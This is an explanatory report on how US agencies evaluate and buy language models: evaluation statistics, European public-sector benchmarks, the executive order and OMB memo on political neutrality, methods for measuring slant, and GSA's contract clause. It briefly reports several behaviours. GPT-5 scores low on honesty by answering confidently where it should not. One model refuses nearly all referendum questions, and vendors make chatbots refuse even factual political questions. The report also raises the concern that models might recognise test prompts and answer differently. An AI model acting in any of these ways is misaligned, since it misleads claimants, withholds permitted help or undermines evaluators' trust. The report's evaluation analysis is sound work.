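Suppose the Household Benefits Administration tests two models for its public chatbot, each on 300 questions from claimants. Model A answers 92% correctly and Model B answers 94%. The agency still doesn't know which model is more accurate, because a test of this size can't reliably detect a two-point gap.

### When a two-point lead decides nothing

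The 300 questions are a sample of the millions that claimants will ask, and a different 300 would have given somewhat different scores. In its report AI 800-3, NIST says evaluators should make clear whether they are measuring accuracy on one fixed test or on similar questions in general. The agency cares about similar questions in general, so it has to allow for the effect of chance on which questions were picked.

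*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate a score's margin of error. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. With 300 questions, the margin is 3.1 points for Model A and 2.7 for Model B. The gap between the scores has a larger margin, √(3.1² + 2.7²) or about 4.1 points, because both scores may be off. Model B could really be ahead by 6 points, or Model A could be ahead by 2.

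To plan a bigger test, the agency has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If the models get separate sets of questions, each must answer about 2,500:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 0.02² ≈ 2,550

The agency can save work by giving both models the same questions. Many of the same questions will probably be easy or hard for both models, so comparing their answers question by question removes some of the noise. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, a figure Miller uses as an illustration, about 1,300 shared questions are enough. With 300, the margin on the gap between their scores is still 2.9 points.

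Related questions add less information than independent ones. If the agency writes 150 questions and translates them all into Spanish, it doesn't have 300 independent questions, because a model that misreads a rule in English will often misread it in Spanish. Miller calculated the effect for Anthropic's models. On a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, the correct standard error was nearly 1.9 times what the simple formula gives. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times what the formula gives.

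Published scores often come with no margin of error, or one that is too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true margin for a score reported with a margin of 3 points could be between 5 and 7.5 points.

An agency that compares more bidders is also more likely to find a difference between models that isn't real. Six models form 15 pairs, and if the agency accepts a 5% chance of a false difference in each pair, it may well find at least one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. Claims that one model beat another held up only in an analysis that compared the models question by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

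### Tests built for governments

Few agencies will write 2,500 questions for one chatbot, so a reliable benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring, would help. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked for a suitable one among benchmarks for AI agents. Drawing on research into public administration, they argued that a benchmark should use realistic tasks from the public sector and link them as a real process does. It should also report cost and fairness, meaning how well the system works for different groups of people.

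Researchers collected more than 1,300 papers and had an open OpenAI model label each one, after checking its labels against their own on a sample. No benchmark met all the criteria. About 21% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and 77.6% reported neither. Only eight benchmarks tested a linked process specific to the public sector, on subjects such as court administration and climate finance.

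Rystrøm and colleagues are confident in this result partly because the model generally applied labels more often than the human labellers did. That was true for realism and linked tasks, but the model labelled only 15% of papers as relevant to the public sector, while people labelled 23.5% that way. The review may therefore have missed some relevant benchmarks. It is less likely to have missed a complete one, since only a single paper reported both cost and fairness.

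Two teams in Europe have built their own tests of ordinary language tasks. One, at Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and digital identity company, observed that public bodies often choose a model because of media coverage or the developer's nationality. Its paper, *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), tested 39 models on ten German datasets. The models had to summarise documents, answer questions from a supplied text and pick out topics. The team also measured how often answers went beyond the supplied text, how the models handled German politics and constitutional values, how much energy they used, and how much their developers disclosed.

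Mistral Large 3 scored best at summarising, the older Mistral Large 2.1 at answering questions, and Google's small Gemma2 9B at picking out topics. But the top 16 models in question answering were too close to separate, and ten models tied for the best overall performance. These ties may be partly due to the method. The team checked whether the models' margins of error overlapped. Because all the models had answered the same questions, the team could have used Miller's paired comparison, which would probably have separated some of them.

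*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), by the same team, reports more on governance. It uses the same 39 models, so its results don't independently confirm the first paper's. Estimated energy use ranged from 0.647 to 40.6 watt-hours per query, a 63-fold difference. Developers' disclosures scored between 18 and 38 points out of 42 and gave the least information about computing and energy. When asked whether German parties agreed with particular policies, the best two models were right 67% of the time, compared with 47.5% for always answering "agree".

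For *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), Samson, Gornishka and colleagues worked with Amsterdam's city staff to decide what to test. They set up a nine-member advisory board, interviewed 18 people about how the city chooses models, and surveyed 429 users of its internal chatbot. They then tested 31 models in Dutch on factual knowledge, honesty, social bias, energy and cost, and on simplifying and summarising text. They also recorded how open each developer was about its training data.

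The team measured honesty separately because board members said they could accept a model that didn't answer, as long as it was open about its limits. The team had various language models draft prompts that a model should not simply answer, such as questions with a false premise or missing information. They then checked and corrected the drafts by hand and kept 530. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best score for factual knowledge, 0.76 out of 1, but scored only 0.14 for honesty. Its predecessor GPT-4o scored 0.73 for knowledge and 0.43 for honesty. The knowledge test had only 300 questions, so the small difference in knowledge could be due to chance, but the difference in honesty is far too large to be.

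Samson and colleagues write that GPT-5 was the least honest model, although four models scored lower in their full results. They also turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning, so GPT-5 might do better in normal use. Even so, the result matters for a benefits chatbot, because a claimant is more likely to act on a confident wrong answer than on advice to call the helpline.

| Study | Material | Measures | Not tested |
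|---|---|---|---|
| Rystrøm and colleagues | 1,300+ papers on agent benchmarks | Linked tasks, realism, public-sector relevance, cost, fairness | Any model's performance |
| Dalerci and colleagues, MÖVE | 39 models, ten German datasets | Three language tasks, unsupported claims, energy, disclosure, politics and values | Security, social fairness, longer conversations, agents |
| Dalerci and colleagues, second paper | The same 39 models | Energy, disclosure, party positions | Other governance risks, such as security |
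| Samson and colleagues | 31 models, in Dutch | Knowledge, honesty, bias, energy, cost, openness about training data, two writing tasks | Safety, political bias, answers from the city's own documents |

### Where the rankings agree and differ

Neither European team found a model that was best at everything, but some models did well in both teams' tests. Mistral Large 3, for example, came first for summarising in German and second in Dutch. Both teams also found that a bigger model isn't always better.

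Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose training data is public, ranked third for answering questions in MÖVE but 19th for factual knowledge in Amsterdam. Much of the gap is probably due to how the tests work. MÖVE gave the model a text and asked about it, while Amsterdam tested what the model already knew. A benefits chatbot works from the agency's documents, so MÖVE's test is closer to its job. But Apertus's third place in MÖVE means little because 16 models are tied.

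The teams also differ on whether better models have to cost more and use more energy. Samson and colleagues found that they generally do. Dalerci and colleagues found the same at the extremes, but Gemma2 9B had the fifth-best overall performance and was among the most efficient models. For summaries, Mistral Large 3 used an estimated 27 times as much energy as GPT-4o Mini and scored only 0.01 higher. The energy figure for GPT-4o Mini is partly a guess because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size.

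The two sets of energy figures are not directly comparable. Amsterdam measured between 3 and 77 watt-hours for a thousand prompts, while the least efficient model in MÖVE, DeepSeek R1, used an estimated 40.6 watt-hours for a single query. MÖVE's estimates also leave out the energy a model uses to read its input. For tasks with long documents and very short answers, the energy the team measured was up to nine times the estimate. The benefits chatbot reads 6,000 tokens for every 400 it writes, so estimates like these could be too low for it.

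### Why general leaderboards mislead a public buyer

General leaderboards rank models on tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding, mostly in English. Amsterdam's staff told Samson and colleagues that leaderboards were hard to use, and even technical employees struggled to connect the scores to their own projects. Some added that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top-scoring model and ignore others that might work just as well.

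An English score can be a poor guide to a model's performance in other languages. EuroLLM 1.7B, a small model built for European languages, wrote fewer than half of its MÖVE summaries in German. Larger models are much more reliable, but the benefits agency would still need to test a model's Spanish answers separately.

A high score on one test also doesn't guarantee that a model will handle local law well. Alibaba's Qwen3 4B came first on one set of German public-administration questions but 20th on another about legal texts averaging 5,500 words. Across all models, the share of claims supported by the text fell from 76% to 54% on the legal set. Flawed reference answers may explain some of this drop, because the team collected them from websites without checking each one. A model could also know US law well in general and still apply last year's income limit for heating support.

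A leaderboard score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. Suppose two models each score 94%. One always gets the same 6% of questions wrong, while the other has a 6% chance of getting any question wrong each time someone asks it. The agency could find the consistent model's mistakes and correct many of them by rewriting the agency's documents. With the inconsistent model, two neighbours could ask the same question about rent support and get different answers. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to draft NIST guidance on testing, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models and argues that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient". The agency can measure consistency by asking each question several times, though this doesn't replace testing with new questions.

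Many leaderboards leave out cost. In Amsterdam's tests, GPT-4o cost about ten times as much per prompt as Mistral Small 24B, although their scores for knowledge and honesty were within three points of each other. The city's bill would depend on its own prompts, but a cost difference that large is likely to matter.

Scores also go out of date quickly. The newest models in MÖVE came out in December 2025, six months before the paper. Neither European team tested GPT-5.6, which OPM's chatbot runs on, or any Claude or Gemini model. Vendors also update the models inside their products, so an agency could choose a model for its score and then run a different one.

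The prompt can also change how models rank. Dalerci and colleagues gave 15 models three versions of a prompt for summarising EU legal documents, and some models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking. The strongest and weakest groups stayed mostly the same. An agency can therefore use a relevant benchmark to rule out weak models and make a shortlist, as Samson and colleagues recommend for theirs. It should then choose among the finalists by testing them with its own prompts and documents.

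### Scoring two models for the benefits chatbot

Suppose the Household Benefits Administration gets the money for a proper test and asks both models the same 3,000 questions. Model A still scores 92% and Model B 94%, and the test is now large enough to trust the gap. But Model A's mistakes are less dangerous. When it is unsure, it often tells people to call the helpline, which the agency counts as a wrong answer even though it does little harm. Model B more often tells eligible people that they don't qualify for support.

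The agency also considers cost and accessibility. Federal law requires its website to work for disabled people, so the agency treats that as a minimum and scores how usable the answers are. It asks Spanish speakers, people with limited reading skills and people who use screen readers to act on the answers, and records how many succeed.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | How the agency gives points |
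|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92% (6 points) | 94% (7 points) | Half a point for each percentage point above 80% |
| Seriously harmful answers | 4 in 1,000 (8 points) | 10 in 1,000 (5 points) | Start at 10, lose one for every 2 in 1,000 |
| Yearly cost | $100,000 (5 points) | $40,000 (8 points) | Start at 10, lose one for every $20,000 |
| Testers who could use the answers | 70% (7 points) | 80% (8 points) | One point for every 10% |

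The winner depends on how much weight the agency gives each measure:

| Priority | Accuracy | Harm | Cost | Accessibility | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 6.5 | **7.0** |
| Avoiding harm | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% | **7.1** | 6.3 |
| Saving money | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 6.0 | **7.4** |

If the other three measures share the remaining weight equally, Model A wins once harm counts for more than about 36%.

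The points scale can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the agency gave the more accurate model 10 points for accuracy and the other model none. Model B would then win by 6.9 to 5.9 even with the weights for avoiding harm, because a two-point difference in accuracy would be scored as the largest possible difference. If an agency publishes its weights but not its scale, bidders can't work out what it values.

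The agency can check its weights by working out what they imply in dollars. With five million questions a year, Model A would give 20,000 seriously harmful answers and Model B 50,000. Model A costs $60,000 more, so if the agency chose it, it would pay $2 for each seriously harmful answer avoided. That seems cheap if a claimant could otherwise lose months of heating support. If the agency agrees, it could set a maximum rate of seriously harmful answers and compare only the models that meet it, so that a low price can't make up for exceeding that rate.

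This approach needs a large test. With 300 questions, the agency would expect about one harmful answer from Model A and three from Model B, which is far too few to tell the models apart. If it gave each model a separate set of questions, it would need roughly 3,000 per model to detect this difference reliably.

No statistical method can determine which weights are right for the agency. In Amsterdam, the advisory board gave inclusion its highest rating, while the chatbot's users cared most about quality and factual accuracy and gave inclusion a much lower score. Those users were city employees, so the survey doesn't show what residents would have chosen. The benefits agency should ask claimants what matters to them before it sets its weights, because the mistakes will affect them.

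### Should agencies share a public test?

If an expert needs ten minutes to write and check each question, a test of 2,500 questions takes more than ten weeks of full-time work. Agencies that share a test could split this work and compare results, and small agencies could use a test they couldn't have built themselves. If the test were public, outsiders could also find mistakes in the questions and check whether an agency had bought a weak model. They can't do that with USAi's scores, which only agencies see. Britain already has a possible starting point in CitizenQuery-UK, which Dalerci and colleagues describe as a set of 22,000 questions about government policies and services.

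The main objection to a public test is that vendors would train their models on its questions. This could help claimants if the models learned to apply benefit rules carefully. But a model might only memorise the answers, and then it would score well on the test but make mistakes as soon as the agency changed an income limit.

MÖVE offers some evidence on how much private questions matter. It kept its own datasets private and compared model rankings from all the data with rankings from the public data alone. The two were similar overall, but in question answering 41% of the models moved by at least five places. This doesn't show that developers had trained on the public questions, since the private ones also covered different subjects and MÖVE didn't check for it.

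A sensible compromise is to publish some questions as examples, keep the rest secret, and replace the secret ones regularly. NIST's new evaluation platform already uses data that isn't public. But secret sets have to be large to be useful. MÖVE's private legal set has only 129 questions, so a score of 92% has a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

Agencies would also have to agree on how to mark the answers. Few have the staff to mark thousands by hand, so they would probably have another model do it. Dalerci and colleagues had three models judge the same answers and found that only one of their five comparisons met the usual standard for acceptable agreement. GPT-4o Mini was especially strict about whether the supplied text supported an answer, and sometimes marked down answers that matched the reference exactly. For a shared test, agencies should use the same judge for every vendor and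 have benefits experts check a sample of its marks.

Keeping questions secret is also difficult when the model runs on a vendor's computers, because the agency has to send the questions there to run the test. OMB's limits on training with government data are applied through the contract, and an agency that is still comparing bidders hasn't signed one. The agency would need the same protection in the terms of the trial.

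## Can a model be rejected for its political slant?

On paper, federal agencies must reject any LLM whose developer deliberately built a hidden political slant into it. President Trump set this condition on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies may buy only LLMs that follow two Unbiased AI Principles:

- Truth-seeking: models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
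- Ideological neutrality: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't distort their answers to favour "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

The order follows "dogmas" with "such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), memorandum M-26-04, explains how agencies should apply the principles but omits "such as DEI". OMB's version reads as more neutral, but the order still binds agencies.

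### What the memorandum covers

OMB applies the principles to any LLM an executive agency buys, including one inside a larger software product, so they would cover the Household Benefits Administration's chatbot whether the agency bought the model directly or through an integrator. National security systems, AI that a contractor uses for its own administrative work, and models under a free, open-source licence are exempt, though agencies should still check the open-source models before use.

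Every solicitation or order for an LLM issued since 11 December 2025 must include terms on the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. OMB also wants agencies to amend older contracts where practicable, before they use an option to extend them. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but the executive order has no end date.

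Hickok calls the treatment of older contracts a "massive loophole", because most of the big developers already had federal contracts. The loophole has probably shrunk since she wrote in March 2026, because agencies' orders for ChatGPT or Claude under the autumn agreements count as new and need the new terms.

### The evidence a vendor must supply

OMB requires agencies to ask for a minimum set of documents and lets them ask for more, depending on how they plan to use the model.

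| Set | Evidence | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Acceptable use policy | Uses the developer allows and forbids |
| Minimum | Model, system or data card | Usually a summary of training, known risks and test scores |
| Minimum | User resources | Tutorials, developer guides and similar help |
| Minimum | Feedback channel | A contact or inbox for reporting outputs that violate the principles |
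| Enhanced | Training activities | Steps that affect accuracy, system prompts, content filters, red-teaming, and any foreign training or changes made to satisfy foreign rules |
| Enhanced | Evaluations | Results and methods of bias tests; scores for honesty, helpfulness and accuracy |
| Enhanced | Controls | Settings for the agency's own instructions, tools for comparing models, and source citations |
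| Enhanced | Third-party modifications | Prompts, filters or extra training that a vendor added to another developer's model |

A vendor could supply the whole minimum set without measuring its model's political slant. OMB suggests that agencies may need more for models the public uses, so the Household Benefits Administration could reasonably ask for the bias tests as well. But *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a study of how governments use system prompts to regulate AI, finds no clear requirement to evaluate a model's performance and no method for doing so.

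OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a contracting officer could hardly detect a political slant by examining them.

An agency can also use the documents to compare offers if it includes a suitable evaluation factor in the solicitation. A slanted model might then lose points without being disqualified. After the award, a single slanted answer would not normally end the contract. OMB wants agencies to be able to terminate for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor would first have a reasonable period to fix the problem, and after that would also pay for removing the system.

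### How the Energy Department wrote its clause

The Department of Energy (2026) turned these instructions into a contract clause in an acquisition letter of 8 May. The clause is stricter than Trump's order in one respect, because a contractor could breach it unintentionally. The order forbade developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments, while the clause has contractors promise that their systems will not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default.

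The contractor must test for ideological and demographic bias, using prompt pairs where feasible. Each pair is two requests that differ only in their political side, such as one asking for arguments in favour of higher heating support and one asking for arguments against it. The contractor must recheck its compliance every year and give Energy a summary on request. If Energy finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense.

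If the contractor doesn't fix a serious violation in time, Energy can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend some of the AI's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. Energy didn't explicitly require the contractor to pay decommissioning costs, although the order tells agencies to do so where the law allows.

The most useful part for a benefits office may have little to do with politics. Energy's contractors must give written notice before changing a model or its filters in ways likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. For a new model, FedRAMP usually requires notice only afterwards. Unlike OMB, Energy also tells its buyers to put minimum accuracy thresholds in solicitations, though it lets them choose the numbers.

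The clause does not yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The department said that applying the policy to research was complex and promised further guidance.

The Defense Department took longer, issuing three templates on 20 October, more than seven months after OMB's deadline, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Buyers can use the templates to choose which documents to request, to instruct bidders and to write the contract. John Tenaglia, the official who issued them, said compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory but let buyers adapt the wording to each purchase.

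### Has any vendor been refused?

By early December 2026 there was no public record of an agency refusing an LLM or terminating a contract under M-26-04, though an agency could have turned down an offer without announcing the reason. The president's instruction to stop using Anthropic's products came out of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, not a finding under these principles. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in an alert republished by Mondaq, points out that OMB's guidance doesn't prohibit buying any particular model.

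Critics have pushed hardest against Grok. In August 2025, more than 30 groups asked OMB to block it, arguing that it was ideologically biased and lacked safety testing (Axios, 2025). GSA made Grok available to all agencies the following month. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, repeated the objection in October, and Public Citizen (2026) argued in February that Grok was so unsafe that OMB's own rules required agencies to stop using it.

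Hickok, whose organisation joined the campaign, cites Grok responses that alleged a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that appeared to question the Holocaust death toll. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok found no sign of such repercussions by March 2026. Grok is still in GSA's price table and helps power America.gov.

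The version of Grok that agencies use may behave differently from the one the public used, and Hickok accepts that outsiders can't see what vendors supply to government. The administration could settle whether it does by publishing tests of the government version.

### Can an agency measure slant?

To enforce neutrality, an agency must be able to tell a slanted model from a neutral one, and researchers' methods for doing this give conflicting answers. Researchers usually give a model a political questionnaire and compare its answers with those of parties or voters. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions with those of 184 members of parliament. The models clustered on the centre-left, as in most earlier research.

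Barmettler then gave nine leading models official information about 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the questions in the main test, so the analysis covers the other eight. In the questionnaire, those eight agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, but in the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more. A model's position in the questionnaire didn't predict its position in the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a link.

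Testing models on the referendums may make them look more centrist than they are. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 97.9% of the votes, so it may have memorized some of the results. If the centre usually won, a model that repeated memorized results would resemble a centre party.

Grok voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums, and France's Mistral did so in 40. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which Barmettler interprets as resistance to change. A test made up mostly of progressive proposals would have made Grok look conservative. Mistral's votes were consistent across the four national languages only 50% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4. The benefits agency therefore couldn't assume that a model that seemed neutral in English would also be neutral in Spanish.

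Other researchers have tried to get closer to real behaviour. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compare models' votes with those of parties in parliament. *PoliticsBench* (2026) has models play a role over several turns, for example in a dispute about AI cameras meant to stop muggings. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds open-ended questions to its multiple-choice ones, because models can tend to agree with a statement whatever its content.

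Results differ even among studies that use the same popular questionnaire, the Political Compass. Barmettler cites a study that placed 96.3% of models in the test's libertarian-left quarter. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models gave similar answers, near the middle, whether they had no instruction or were told to act as centrists. Both findings could be right if most models are only slightly left of centre.

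The wording of a test can also create some of the slant it measures. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared prompts made from fixed templates, such as "write an essay about X", with prompts that an AI model wrote to resemble real users' requests. Each set had 2,700 prompts on three policy issues and three international conflicts. The same model got different slant scores from the two sets, especially when the imagined user was neutral. The templates exaggerated its lean toward whatever phrase replaced the X.

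AI judges also distinguished the template prompts more sharply than people did. A model might therefore recognise such a test and answer differently, although Chalkidis did not check whether models do this. This is a concern for prompt pairs because the easiest way to write hundreds of them is from a template.

Suppose the Household Benefits Administration tries 200 prompt pairs on welfare policy, and its judges find the two answers equally good in 150 of them. In the other 50, the model argues better for higher spending 30 times and for lower spending 20 times. A neutral model would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. With 800 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 120 to 80, and a neutral model would produce one at least that uneven less than one time in a hundred. The agency could then be fairly confident that the model leans toward higher spending,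 but it still wouldn't know whether the developer intended it.

Some pairs of prompts also shouldn't get equally strong answers. If one asks for evidence that fraud in heating support is common and the other asks for evidence that it is rare, a truthful model will have more evidence for one side. An agency that demanded equal treatment every time would enforce neutrality at the expense of truth.

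A vendor can avoid many of these problems by making the model refuse political questions, as America.gov's chatbot began to do. This is sensible when a claimant wants to debate welfare policy, but much less helpful if the model also refuses to answer "Why did Congress cut my heating support?", which has a factual answer.

An agency may still be able to compare two bidders' models. Barmettler cites research in which the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing of questions less than 2%. A test could therefore show fairly reliably that one model is to the left of another, even if it can't show where neutral is. However, Barmettler's own results suggest that the order might change on a different test.

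### The dispute over the standard

Claimants can't choose which model a benefits office uses, so a political judgment by a few developers could reach millions of people with the government's apparent approval. This concern supports the administration's case even if slant can't be measured perfectly. Trump argued in the order that government should hesitate to regulate private AI but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. His first example was a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* quotes the investor and Trump adviser Marc Andreessen, who called such results "100% intentional".

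This argument is strongest against political judgments that are hidden from users. The order lets a developer keep a judgment that users can readily see, so developers can still take different approaches. But two of Trump's three examples are about images, while the order's binding duties cover language models.

Critics object that the standard is itself political. Trump's definition of DEI includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many researchers study. A model that accurately summarised their work could satisfy the first principle but seem to violate the second. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, credited the conservative strategist Chris Rufo with defining "woke" for the order.

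Brookings describes how Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, interpreted neutrality. He wrote to four technology companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among five presidents on antisemitism. He accused them of disregarding "objective historical facts", although such a ranking is largely a matter of opinion. Bailey wasn't applying the federal order, but a federal official could make the same mistake.

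*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that because people can always dispute what counts as bias, the policy turns contracts into a way to discipline developers. In The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Center for Civil Rights and Technology rejects the idea of "woke AI" and distinguishes between AI that discriminates and AI that works for everyone.

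Vendors mostly complain that the standard is vague and that they can't control the outcome. GSA has softened the accuracy wording in its own AI clause since the first draft, but companies still found the term "unbiased AI principles" unclear in August, Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. One industry coalition said that contractors who only operate someone else's model generally can't guarantee its neutrality. R Street, a free-market think tank, thinks the order's flexibility could limit overreach but still expects developers to face new costs.

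So far there is more evidence of weak enforcement than of a purge. The critics' fear still has some basis, because a developer worried about losing contracts might change its model before anyone complains, which would leave no record of a refusal. The evidence that developers are doing this is thin. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* offers only an anecdotal impression that GPT-5 became less politically forthright than its predecessor.

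Some people who dislike the motive behind the transparency duties still support them. When Trump signed the order, Hughes (2025), in *Transparency requirements in Trump AI order could offer insight into LLMs*, saw a chance to learn how the models work. Hickok calls OMB's memorandum "a good starting point", and she is right that it asks for useful things. Whatever its position on DEI, a benefits office needs to know how a model responds when information is incomplete, what its filters block and what an integrator has changed.

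Her main objection is that vendors evaluate themselves and OMB doesn't specify how much detail they must give. She notes that xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 doesn't include the word "bias". The memorandum also gives the public no right to see what vendors disclose. The Household Benefits Administration could do better on its own by requiring bias results in its solicitation, running its own prompt pairs in English and Spanish, and publishing both sets of results when it launches the chatbot.

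## What must a vendor accept in the contract?

Vendors that sell LLMs through GSA are now subject to a standard contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, which covers government data, testing and changes to the model. It turns parts of OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, into terms a contracting officer can enforce. GSA produced three versions in 2026. The first included a licence for agencies to use a model for any legal purpose, even one the developer's own policy prohibited. GSA dropped that licence, but the final version lets the government suspend use of a model at any time.

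### The three versions

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". After industry objected, GSA published a narrower proposal in June, which drew more than 75 comments. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two versions. At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it use new terms before completing formal rulemaking. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and an alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describe the issued clause. The table also uses PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026) for some of the June terms and Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) for some of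 the October ones.

| Term | March draft | June proposal | Deviation effective 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, except incidental uses and common commercial products | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature, including office software; not contractors' internal tools |
| Licence to the government | Any lawful government purpose | Only the work described in the contract | No reported change from June |
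| Foreign components | Banned | US-controlled models preferred; incidental foreign parts allowed; parts controlled by adversary governments banned | Rules on origin and foreign control remain, with exceptions for some open models |
| Open models | No exception | Open-source parts allowed if they add no security or foreign-control risk | Exception for fully open models and open components, but not for open-weight models |
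| Government data | Government owns it; no training on it; deletion at the end | Same, with protection for the vendor's existing material | Also protects material the vendor develops independently; covers records that reveal how government works |
| Factual accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Vendor must ensure the model follows the principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and open about uncertainty |
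| Testing rights | Automated tests at any time; vendor must supply the tools | Automated tests at any time | Automated tests; vendor must make best efforts to supply the tools |
| Notice of changes | Within 7 days of identifying a harmful change; 30 or 15 days to try a successor | Vendor must report material changes | Same periods as March, with looser terms when another company retires the model |
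| Suspension and termination costs | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem; no cap on the cost of removing the system | Same suspension right; written notice first, and a cap set by the contracting officer | Suspension at any time; cap of 25% of the affected order |

GSA also widened the clause's scope in one respect. In June it exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, but the October clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. An agency that gets an AI assistant as an upgrade to its office software could therefore have stronger rights under GSA's clause than under M-25-22, which may exempt the same upgrade.

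### The licence for "any lawful Government purpose"

The March licence was irrevocable for the length of the contract. GSA also wrote that the system must not refuse to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though it did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would probably have had to remove filters that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept refusals that the model learned in training.

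Suppose the Household Benefits Administration wanted to search claimants' chatbot conversations for signs of fraud, but the developer's usage policy prohibited it. Under the March draft, the agency could have gone ahead if the search was legal. Under the June wording, the search would have to be part of the work described in the contract, so the developer would know about it before signing and could decline.

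The licence probably came from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the same freedom. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places the draft's release just after the government's "very public breakup" with the company. That timing suggests a connection, but the draft is dated February, so GSA may have begun writing it before the breakup.

The reason for the removal is also partly a guess, because GSA told companies it would consider their comments on the March draft but not formally respond to them. Industry pushback is the obvious explanation. The licence would have overridden usage policies, which are among the terms developers care about most. Developers with the strictest policies would have faced the most pressure, and some might have left the Schedule. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence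 (PSC, 2026).

Civilian agencies can therefore choose among more models than they might have under the March draft, provided their use fits the developer's policy. But the October clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms, so a developer can't, for example, use its standard terms of service to take back the government's testing rights.

### How the remaining duties affect the choice

The vendor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate. The period starts when the vendor identifies the change, by which time the new version may already be answering claimants. The benefits chatbot handles about 96,000 questions a week, so if a new version raised the rate of seriously harmful answers from 4 to 10 in 1,000, it would give about 575 more of them in the week before the deadline. The total would be higher if the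 vendor was slow to notice the problem.

A vendor that never tests its updates may have nothing to report, so the agency should ask bidders how they test new versions. The Energy Department's clause is safer in this respect because it requires notice before some changes.

GSA does require earlier action when a vendor replaces or retires a model. The vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 calendar days, or 15 for a minor version. An agency with no test ready will struggle to use this time, because writing and checking 3,000 questions at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, or about three experts working full-time for the 30 days. An agency that kept its questions from the original purchase could start testing on the first day. When comparing bids, an agency could also treat a developer's record of retiring models as a cost,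 since each retirement means another round of testing.

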